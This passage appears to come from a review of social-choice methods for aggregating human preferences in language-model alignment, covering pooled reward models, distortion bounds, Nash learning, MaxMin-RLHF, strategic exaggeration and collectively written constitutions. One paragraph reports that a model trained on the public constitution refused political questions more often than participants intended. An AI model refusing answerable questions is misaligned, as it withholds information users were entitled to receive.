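To test the method on more realistic preferences, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people. Each was a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model gave each persona's probability of preferring one response to the other for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility vector to each persona and used the plain average of these vectors as the target. With 200,000 simulated choices, the ordinary fit pointed 63 degrees away from the target and the sign estimator 41 degrees. The ordinary fit ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the target, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator.

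The personas' preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the improvement doesn't depend on perfect symmetry. But the target average assumes that everyone has the same noise scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether that average gives each person the right weight.

### The same comparisons from different populations

No method of analysing pooled comparisons can recover average utility in general. In the two-group example, people chose the new response 52.6% of the time although its average utility was −0.2. They would choose it at the same rate if everyone gained about 0.10 from it. The data from these two populations look identical however many people take part, but a utilitarian should reject the response in the first population and accept it in the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist whenever the function that turns utility gaps into choice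 probabilities isn't linear.

Other welfare rules have the same difficulty. If people choose each of two responses half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Maximin could treat these cases very differently.

Asking each person more questions helps, but only slowly if we just average individual fits. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity? (2026)* proves that, for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per person, the average of these fits has the wrong sign for some populations. Adding more people doesn't correct the error. To guarantee the right order for responses whose average utilities differ by ε, the number of comparisons per person must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε², so a gap half as large requires about four times as many.

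Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough if people's preferences have a simple enough structure, because the combinations of answers reveal which types of people exist and how common they are. *Learning Correlated Reward Models (2025)* assumes that the utilities of different responses follow a joint normal distribution and proves that choices between two responses can't reveal how those utilities are correlated, so it proposes asking people to pick the best of three. All these methods still measure each person's utility in units of noise, so they must also assume a common noise scale.

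### How much average utility a rule can lose

A rule that can't always find the best response may still find a fairly good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method falls short by its distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. The bounds on distortion cover the worst possible population.

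Gölz and colleagues assume that every person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise scale. The parameter β is 1 divided by that noise scale, so a higher β means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). They also prove that the Borda rule's distortion never exceeds the square of this bound.

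| β | Picks the better response when the gap is 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The flattening of the logistic function determines the best possible guarantee. At β = 5, a very small gain in utility raises the chance of choosing a response by 1.25 per unit of gain, while a gain of 1 raises it by only 0.493. A rule based only on choices can therefore overweight many tiny gains relative to a few large ones by a factor of 2.53 (1.25/0.493).

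To show that this can happen, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority cares a lot about one response. Suppose β = 5 and 2.47% of people give one response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining people give that response 0 and every other response 0.01. The population as a whole chooses each response half the time in every comparison, so no rule can identify the one the minority wants. The minority's preferred response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for any other.

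These guarantees depend on where zero is as well as on a common unit, because distortion is a ratio. Adding 0.5 to everybody's utilities in the last example would leave the choices and the utilitarian ranking the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.03. The guarantees also assume that nobody's utilities vary by more than the common limit of 1. A person whose utilities vary by 30 noise units, like the users who lost 30 above, fits within the limit only if β is at least 30, and the best possible guarantee is then about 15.

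The results for RLHF get worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Two people in 10,000 assign a utility of 1 to b and 0 to a and c. Everyone else assigns 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a about 2.2 times. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the pooled fit therefore gives b a higher score than a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, and the limit on training keeps it that way, training moves the model toward b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, instead of a, which has an average of 0.1.

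Gölz and colleagues use more extreme versions of such examples to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The examples require a severe mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model. In the example above, a and b must each make up less than about 1 in 21,000 of the sampled responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when developers sample comparisons from the starting model.

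### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery achieves the best possible guarantee in the table. It assigns a probability to each response so that, if we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least half of people prefer the response from the maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984.

Decline beats both other responses in the example, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. The lottery mixes responses only if no single response beats or ties with all the others. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then chooses A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. These probabilities balance wins and losses against each response. For example, B's losses to A cancel out C's wins over A.

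Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to a language model's policy. Developers train the model to produce responses that people prefer to those of an opponent, usually an earlier version of the model, until no permitted policy would beat it on average. They don't have to reduce the comparisons to a single score for each response.

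Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, however developers sample the pairs and even if training must keep the model close to its starting point. The policy it learns at worst ties with the policy that has the highest average utility, so the factor caused by the flattening of the logistic function enters the guarantee only once. That factor appears twice in the Borda proof, which compares both the winner and the best response with the sampled rivals.

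Maximal lotteries use only the shares of people who choose each response. If people always choose what they prefer, the rule needs no comparison of utilities between people, treats everyone alike and has no dictator. It avoids Arrow's theorem because it returns a lottery instead of a ranking. In the example, adding the ridicule response doesn't change the lottery, since a majority still prefers decline to everything else. Adding exact copies of a response never helps that response, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can change the lottery.

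Nash learning doesn't recover the information missing from people's choices, either. In the two-group example, it would select the new response, which 53% of people pick, even though its average utility is negative. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how far average utility can fall below the best available but doesn't ensure that every pair is ranked correctly.

The guarantee also implies little about particular groups, because Nash learning optimises over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model respond differently to people in different groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and training allows the model to choose it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

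A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings to measure welfare. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The theory makes the same assumptions about utilities and noise as the earlier work, and the test treats equal ratings from two people as equal enjoyment.

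### When the reward model reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, the pooled fit satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone prefers y to z, y does better than z against every rival, so y has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has rated. It computes scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others too.

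In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this restriction can make the model reverse a unanimous preference. They showed that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the reversal can occur with the Bradley-Terry loss and many other losses, even if the training data include every annotator's choice for every pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem using an example with only one voter. Three responses have two features each, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). If the voter's utility is half the first feature plus the second, the utilities are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b. If the model's two weights must form a vector of length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.06), which gives c a score of −0.094 and puts it below b.

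The model can reduce its loss most by separating a from the other two responses, which differ from it mainly in the first feature. It therefore puts nearly all its weight on that feature, even though this ranks b and c, which differ much less, in the wrong order. Ordinary training has no such fixed limit on the weights, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement can have the same effect. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a large loss on the comparisons from those who preferred the lower-scored response. This keeps the weights small, and the disputed comparisons can determine their direction even if the model then misranks a pair on which everyone agrees.

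More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree and the voters are split into groups of two thirds and one third. They place two nearly identical responses among others on which the groups disagree completely. Both groups prefer the same one of the two, but the polynomial that best fits the disputed pairs ranks the other one higher. Fourteen responses are enough for degree 3. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and a fixed limit on the size of the parameters.

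A richer set of features can also reveal disagreements that no single score can represent. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first is the information lost when the features treat different responses as the same, and the second is the loss that remains because people's combined preferences contain cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

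Unanimous preferences may be rare among thousands of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when developers train a model on a few written principles and treat each one as a voter. If the principles are helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, the model could give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. This would violate the Pareto condition that the classical theorems assume, so we couldn't use those theorems to identify which rule the model follows, whatever comparisons between people we accept.

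Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward satisfies the condition if the differences between compared responses are equal in size and point in every direction equally often. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully. Even then, the reward can disagree with a consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment (2026)* instead builds the reward from pairwise majorities, with an algorithm that puts the responses with the fewest majority defeats first. The resulting reward provably respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority ranking whenever the majorities are consistent.

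## Separate rewards for each group, then a minimum or a product

In the earlier two-group example, a pooled reward model gave a higher score to a new response that lowered average utility. If developers record who made each choice, they see that the two groups choose the new response 73% and 5% of the time, and can work out that one group gains 1 and the other loses 3. They can then decide how to combine the groups' rewards. A sum weighted by group size ranks the new response lower. A minimum or a product may produce a different ranking, and each rule requires a different comparison between the groups.

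### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of annotators. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u(x, y) is group u's reward for response y to prompt x, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Developers often don't know which group an annotator belongs to, so the method estimates the groups from annotators' choices. It keeps one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that gives their choices the highest probability. It then refits each model to its assigned annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Policy training alternates between finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

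In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favored film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin version produced reviews that were positive and short.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on choices made by annotators simulated with GPT-4. The annotators came from three pairs of groups with different preferences, and the method sorted every annotator into the correct group by the fourth round. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. In the last column, group A outnumbers group B by ten to one.

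| Group | MaxMin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The MaxMin models learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin does better for all six groups, but only by about 3 points on average, and with 50 test prompts that difference could be chance. The last column is stronger evidence that pooling harms small groups. On the first pair of groups, the pooled reward model predicted group B's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal and 42% when group B was outnumbered ten to one.

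Annotators within a group still share one pooled reward, so pooling causes the same problems on a smaller scale if their preferences differ. Developers also have to choose the number of groups, which was two in these tests. *MPO* (2025), which presents a later method for combining trained policies, argues that balancing competing objectives makes MaxMin-RLHF's training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of computation.

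### The missing zero

Maximin has to identify the worst-off group, but choices between responses reveal no common zero. Adding a constant to one group's rewards changes no predicted choice, yet it can change the maximin answer, as in this invented example:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 plus 5 | Group 2 minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
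| Brief | 0 | 3 | 8 | −2 |

With the original numbers, maximin picks the medium response, which gives both groups 2. If we add 5 to group 2's rewards, group 1 gets the lower reward from every response, so maximin picks the detailed one. If we subtract 5 instead, it picks the brief one. In all three versions, group 2 chooses medium over detailed 88% of the time and brief over medium 73% of the time, so we can't learn which version is right by collecting more comparisons.

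In their main text, Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that puts the groups' rewards on a common level, and the usual training loss doesn't do this either. Each group's level therefore depends on incidental details, such as how its reward model was initialized. If one group's model happens to give everything low scores, training will keep favoring that group. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can't correct this, because it is the same for every group. The problem doesn't affect how annotators are sorted into groups, because that depends only on how well each model predicts a person's choices.

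To decide which group is worse off in the GPT-2 test, we would have to know how long a review must be before it is as bad for one group as a gloomy review is for the other. Both measures improved, so a compromise was available, but this doesn't show that the method found the right one.

The win rates in the Tulu 2 test do have a common reference point, because the original model scores 50% against itself for every group. Developers could train on the lower of the two win rates instead of the lower reward. They would then assume that the original model served both groups equally well, and that equal win rates mean equal benefits.

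### A choice of three rules

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) let the developer choose whether to maximise the average, the minimum or the Nash product of M parties' expected rewards, V₁ to V_M. They originally called the second rule "leximin", although leximin also breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off party.

A party can be one person or a whole stakeholder group, and all parties have equal weight. Splitting a group into two parties with the same preferences therefore makes it count twice in the average and the product, but doesn't change the minimum.

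Each party's reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The method assumes that all the parties' weights follow a few common patterns, so one party's comparisons help estimate the other parties' rewards. To avoid relying on poorly supported estimates, the method scores each policy using the least favorable rewards consistent with the data. Zhong and colleagues prove that, under all three rules, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party.

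They tested the Nash version on 24 simulated parties in three clusters, with three prompts and nine possible responses. Three of the responses each suited one cluster, and a fourth was a compromise. The minimum number of comparisons per party ranged from 150 to 3,000, and half the parties supplied twice the minimum. Throughout that range, the method came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party separately or pooling the data. The pooled models stayed far below the best Nash product however much data they had. The test did not involve a language model.

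The Nash product also needs a zero point for each party's rewards, and Zhong and colleagues have changed how they set it. Their original version subtracts either the party's lowest possible reward for the prompt or its reward under a reference policy. Changing the scale or zero of a party's original rewards then doesn't affect the answer. But as with the baselines discussed earlier, the answer depends on the worst response in the set, or on how well the reference policy already serves each party.

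The current version, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, adds the same constant, C₀, to every party's rewards to keep them positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that C₀ cancels from every comparison and that different values may lead to different policies. They use 8.5 in their simulation. If we ignore the small differences within clusters, the best policy then gives each cluster its favorite response to one of the three prompts, and the clusters' average rewards, excluding C₀, are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58. If C₀ is 100, the best policy instead gives the first cluster its favorite response to all three prompts, and the averages are 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58.

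A large constant makes the product behave like a sum, because ln(C₀ + V) is close to ln C₀ + V/C₀ when V is small compared with C₀. The second policy has the higher sum, 2.33 against 2.17. A developer who picks the Nash product because it gives extra weight to badly served parties could therefore lose most of that extra weight by choosing a large constant.

The constant also makes the result depend on noise again. If one party starts choosing twice as consistently, its fitted weights double but C₀ stays the same, so the product isn't just rescaled and the answer can change. Using the same C₀ for everyone also assumes that a response whose features are all zero is equally good for every party. Adding a fixed amount to one feature of every response leaves all the predicted choices the same but shifts the parties' levels by different amounts, which can change the answer under maximin as well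 as under the Nash product.

Zhong and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can represent, such as cyclic ones. For these, they average the parties' margins of preference in each comparison and compute a maximal lottery, which doesn't require a zero point.

### A coin flip as the baseline

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat several such rules as versions of one optimisation problem. They class MaxMin-RLHF, like the 2024 work by Chanwoo Park and colleagues on personalisation and preference aggregation, as a method that optimises for one particular goal given people's underlying types of preference.

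They also define a zero point for welfare that uses only differences in utility. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and picks the first with probability p. If a person's utility for the first response exceeds their utility for the second by d, their welfare from the model is d × (p − 1/2), averaged over the choices the model will face. A model that decides by tossing a coin gives everyone a welfare of 0. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change their welfare, because the constant cancels from d.

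In the running example, answering directly is better than declining by 10 for Ann, but worse by 2 for Ben and 5 for Cat. The utilitarian protocol maximises total welfare, so it always answers directly, which gives Ann a welfare of 5, Ben −1 and Cat −2.5. The harm-bounded protocol maximises the same total but keeps everyone at or above a chosen floor. With a floor of −1, the assistant can answer directly at most 70% of the time, which puts Cat exactly at the floor. The floor works like extra weight for the person it protects. Here Cat's utilities would count 1.6 times as much as the others', which makes the two answers tie. Maximin is the special case that uses the highest floor everyone can meet at once.

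With a floor of 0, the assistant would have to toss a coin to settle this one conflict. But over many questions, people's gains on some can make up for their losses on others. Suppose a second question comes up equally often, and one answer to it gives Ann -2, Ben 2 and Cat 8. If the assistant always gives that answer and always answers the first question directly, Ann's welfare is 2, Ben's is 0 and Cat's is 0.75, so nobody is below the floor.

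A floor of 0 needs no common unit, because multiplying all of Cat's utilities by 10 doesn't change whether she is above or below 0. The utilitarian total, maximin and a floor of −1 all need one. Wojtowicz and colleagues get the unit by fitting Bradley-Terry models with the same noise scale for everyone. If Cat's choices were half as noisy, her fitted loss would be 10 instead of 5, and a floor of −1 would allow the direct answer only 60% of the time.

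Whether the coin flip is a fair baseline depends on which pairs of responses the model faces, because the floor it sets gives less protection to people whom random choices would hurt more. Suppose many of the pairs include an insult to Cat's religion. Tossing a coin would be terrible for Cat, so avoiding the insults is enough to put her far above zero. The protocol can then overrule her on ordinary questions without taking her below the floor.

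Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the protocols to human choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model responses and trolley problems. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators in the five-country survey of chatbot preferences described earlier. Under the utilitarian protocol and ordinary pooled RLHF, some annotators did worse than they would have under a coin flip. The harm-bounded protocol prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

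These welfare figures are only as reliable as the fitted utilities. On comparisons left out of the fitting, the models predicted 88% of people's choices about kidneys, 80% about food distribution, 75% about language-model responses and 60% about trolley problems. For the trolley problems, the average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every choice. The fits therefore overstate how sure people were of their choices and would make a poor basis for a rule that depends on the strength of preferences.

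### When exaggeration pays

If a rule responds to the size of people's numbers, people can gain by misreporting them. In the original table of ratings, Cat gives 1 to direct, 4 to balanced and 6 to decline, and can get decline chosen by changing a single rating:

- The utilitarian rule picks direct, with a sum of 16. If Cat raises decline to 10, its sum becomes 17.
- The Nash product with a baseline of 0 picks balanced, with 64. If Cat raises decline to 7, its product becomes 70.
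- Maximin also picks balanced. If Cat lowers it to 1, decline has the highest minimum.

Under maximin, people gain by appearing worse off than they are. Under the Nash product, a person can't change the outcome by multiplying all their ratings by the same number, but they can by changing a single rating.

Annotators who only choose between responses can exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. In the earlier example, Eli picked his preferred answer 73% of the time. If he always picked it, a reward model would treat his preference as much stronger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of pooled RLHF, people always benefit from choosing as though their preferences were stronger than they are. However much someone exaggerates, exaggerating a little more would help, so no one has a best strategy.

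A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds if each question has its own vote, only the direction of each person's preference counts, and extra support never hurts a response. Majority voting on each pair is strategyproof, and so is random dictatorship, in which we draw a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying in this lottery because a report matters only if we draw the person who made it, and then that person gets their choice. A single model can match or come arbitrarily close to the lottery's average welfare, so developers don't need a separate model for each person.

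Pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship if annotators always choose the response they prefer, each annotator has a fixed share of the comparisons, and training covers the same mix of questions as deployment. This also assumes that the model picks responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts, rather than always picking the higher-scoring one.

Random dictatorship needs no comparison between people, but it ignores how much is at stake for them. It would answer Ann, Ben and Cat's question directly only a third of the time, for a total welfare of −0.5, compared with 1.5 under the utilitarian protocol. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the entire best possible total. The loss was smaller in their four datasets, and smallest where people agreed most. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people favoring each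 option.

| Decisions | Loss of total welfare | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues keep more information about preference strength. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, Kleine Buening's group shows that noisy labelers can manipulate ordinary RLHF and proposes an approximately strategyproof method based on the median of separately fitted parameters. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people's fitted weights for a feature are 1, 2 and 6, raising the 6 to 60 increases the average from 3 to 21 but leaves the median at 2.

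How much exaggeration matters depends on who supplies the data. Contractors paid to rate responses may care little about how the model behaves. Campaigners in a public consultation have a much stronger reason to exaggerate, and a developer who wants to protect strongly affected minorities can't simply assume that people report the strength of their preferences accurately.

### Choosing the comparison first

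*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* recommends that designers of automatic control systems first decide how far people's costs can be compared, then find which rules for combining them this permits, and only then optimise. A designer who wants a particular rule can also work backwards to see what information it would require.

One of its examples is a road network with 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters, who all finish their trips on a stretch with a fast route and a slow route. If we can compare only changes in delay across commuters, we minimise the total delay, and it doesn't matter who gets the fast route. If we can also compare levels of delay, we may favor the long-distance commuters because they have already waited longer. If we can't compare commuters' delays at all, the paper uses the product of each commuter's savings relative to uncontrolled traffic.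 This requires a weaker form of independence, in which the uncontrolled outcome always remains available as a reference.

Under unit comparability, we can't meaningfully say that one option has a third more welfare than another. In the running example, direct has a sum of 16 and balanced 12, but adding 10 to Ann's ratings makes the sums 26 and 22, and the lead shrinks to 18%. We can still compare improvements. Moving from balanced to direct raises the sum by four times as much as moving from balanced to decline, whatever constants we add. Added constants don't change the percentage losses in the previous table either, because those divide the shortfall from the best policy by the best policy's improvement over a coin flip.

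The price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much worse a group does when its members act in their own interest, can fail the test because it is usually a ratio of two total costs, and adding a constant to one person's costs can change that ratio. The invariant price of anarchy mentioned earlier avoids this by using a weighted Nash product of people's gains over a baseline.

Stating the comparison first can also remove some incentives to exaggerate. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* treats each invariance condition as a limit on how people distort their reports. If distortions stay within that limit, they can't change the ranking a rule produces, provided the rule satisfies the condition.

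In an irrigation example from *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, farmers' benefits from water are hard to compare, so the planner maximises a Nash product, with each farmer's benefit raised to the power of their water rights. If benefits are proportional to water, each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights, so two farmers with rights of 3 and 1 get 75% and 25%. A farmer gains nothing by claiming that every litre is worth twice as much, because this multiplies the product by the same factor for every possible allocation.

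The planner gets this result by ignoring the farmers' fixed costs, which they may not disclose. If the planner subtracted those costs from the benefits, farmers could gain by inventing costs. Suppose two farmers with equal rights share 10 units of water, and one claims a fixed cost worth 2 units. If x is that farmer's share, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x), which is highest when x is 6. Without the claim, the farmer's share would be 5.

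## Comparisons built into collective constitutions

Developers can also ask people to agree on general rules for a model instead of rating its responses. Somebody still has to decide which rules to adopt, how to word them and how to apply them when they conflict. Those decisions give some people more influence than others, even though nobody has to say on a common scale how much a particular answer matters to them.

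### From public statements to a training signal

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 people that matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. The process therefore gave those people no weight, although the technology may affect them too.

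Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. That left 275 statements, though the average participant had cast fewer than 40 votes.

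The researchers ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus and selected from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 because they had counted that many ideas in the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The public constitution has 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's standard one.

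In Constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of responses using written principles, and its choices replace human judgments of which response is less harmful. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both models also learned from the same human feedback on helpfulness, so the training setup, rather than a vote by participants, determined how much that feedback counted relative to the principles.

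| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise how often raters preferred one model to another. A 22-point lead means raters would pick the standard model about 53% of the time, so the two were also close on harmlessness. The clearest difference was in a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. One public principle concerns accessibility for people with disabilities, and the standard constitution has no close equivalent.

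On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to answer more often, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality. Participants had endorsed giving balanced information that reflects all sides, but the model often declined to answer political questions instead.

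None of these tests measures how well the model follows any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025), which presents a method for writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated this.

### What a vote measures

An "agree" vote shows that a rule is above the voter's own line between acceptable and unacceptable, but not how far above. Voting therefore assumes only a shared zero, like the head-count rule described earlier, and anonymity gives every vote the same weight. If Ann mildly favors a rule against discussing religion and Cat opposes it because she relies on such discussions, their votes cancel out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted the statements equally even though some probably matter more to people than others.

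Participants may also have different thresholds for agreeing with a statement. One may agree with anything unobjectionable, while another passes on every rule that isn't important. Polis then records less support from the second participant, even if the two feel the same way about every statement.

A pass also means different things at different stages of the calculation. When Polis sorts people into opinion groups, it codes agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1, so a pass lies halfway between the other two. When it scores a statement, it counts only the share of votes that are agreements. A group with 80 agreements and 20 passes gives a statement the same support as a group with 80 agreements and 20 disagreements.

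### Multiplying agreement across groups

The consensus score comes from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. For each group g and statement s, they estimate the probability that a member of the group agrees as

P(g, s) = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of votes).

The score for s is the product of these probabilities across all groups. The added 1 and 2 pull each estimate toward one half when few people have voted. If four people in each of two groups voted on a statement and all eight agreed, it would score (5/6)², or about 0.69, which is below the cut-off for the public constitution.

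This is a Nash product with groups in place of people, agreement rates in place of utilities, and zero agreement as the baseline. As with any Nash product, the ranking stays the same if one group's rates all fall by a fifth, perhaps because its members pass more often. The selected statements also stay the same, because Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by the number of ideas rather than by a fixed score.

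Lowering all of a group's agreement rates by the same number of percentage points can change the ranking of statements. Suppose 95% of the first group and 80% of the second agree with statement A, while 84% and 90% agree with statement B. Multiplying the two groups' rates ranks A higher, by 0.760 to 0.756. If general distrust of AI lowers both of the second group's rates by 20 points, B ranks higher, by 0.588 to 0.570.

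The product does not depend on how many people are in each group, so votes that count equally when people cast them no longer do when the researchers select the principles. Polis found two groups in the American data, which Huang and colleagues label as having 708 and 386 members, although the total exceeds the 1,002 participants they report. If everyone voted on a statement and the two groups had the same agreement rate, one extra agreement from the smaller group would raise the score 1.8 times as much as one from the larger group.

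*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying groups' approval rates can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that has a majority in both groups. In one example, 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and two statements are each approved by 60 people. The statement approved by 60% of each group scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The statement approved by 30 people in each group scores 3/7 × 1, or about 0.43.

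The score also depends on how people are divided into groups. If we move 20 of the people who disapprove from the larger group to the smaller one, both groups have 50 members and 30 approvers, and the score falls from 0.43 to 0.36 even though nobody has changed their vote on the statement. Polis forms the groups by filling in missing votes with each statement's average, using the votes to place each person on a two-dimensional map, and grouping people who are close together. Votes on other statements can therefore change a statement's score, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one right way to detect the groups.

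The collective constitution's selection method gave some protection to minorities, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to criticise it as a kind of majority rule. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 75% in the smaller one scores 0.71 and misses the cut-off, while one with 86% and 85% scores 0.73 and passes, although fewer people support it overall. But the method protects only minorities that form an opinion group of their own. A rule that would seriously harm 5% of people can still score about 0.90 if those people are spread evenly across both groups.

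Blair and colleagues propose a score that doesn't rely on one set of groups. They split people by whether they approve of a second statement, score the first statement on that split, and average the results over all the other statements. They prove that a score takes this form if and only if it treats voters alike, stays the same when every voter is duplicated, and, when two lists of statements are combined, equals the average of the two lists' scores weighted by their lengths. The score still depends on which statements are listed, because ten versions of one divisive statement give that division ten times the weight.

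They also consider power means for scoring each split. One end of this family is the overall share of people who approve. The other is the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which the Remesh platform uses with groups its organisers usually define in advance. The designer still has to choose how much priority to give the less supportive group.

### The Habermas Machine

A process can use people's rankings of whole statements instead of their approvals. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does this for small groups discussing political questions, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The same approach could draft principles for a model. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants in Britain.

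Each member of a group, typically five people, writes a short opinion. One language model drafts candidate group statements, and another predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member and combines the rankings with the Schulze method. This method picks the draft that beats every other draft by a majority, if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of majorities. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner and repeat the process with revised drafts.

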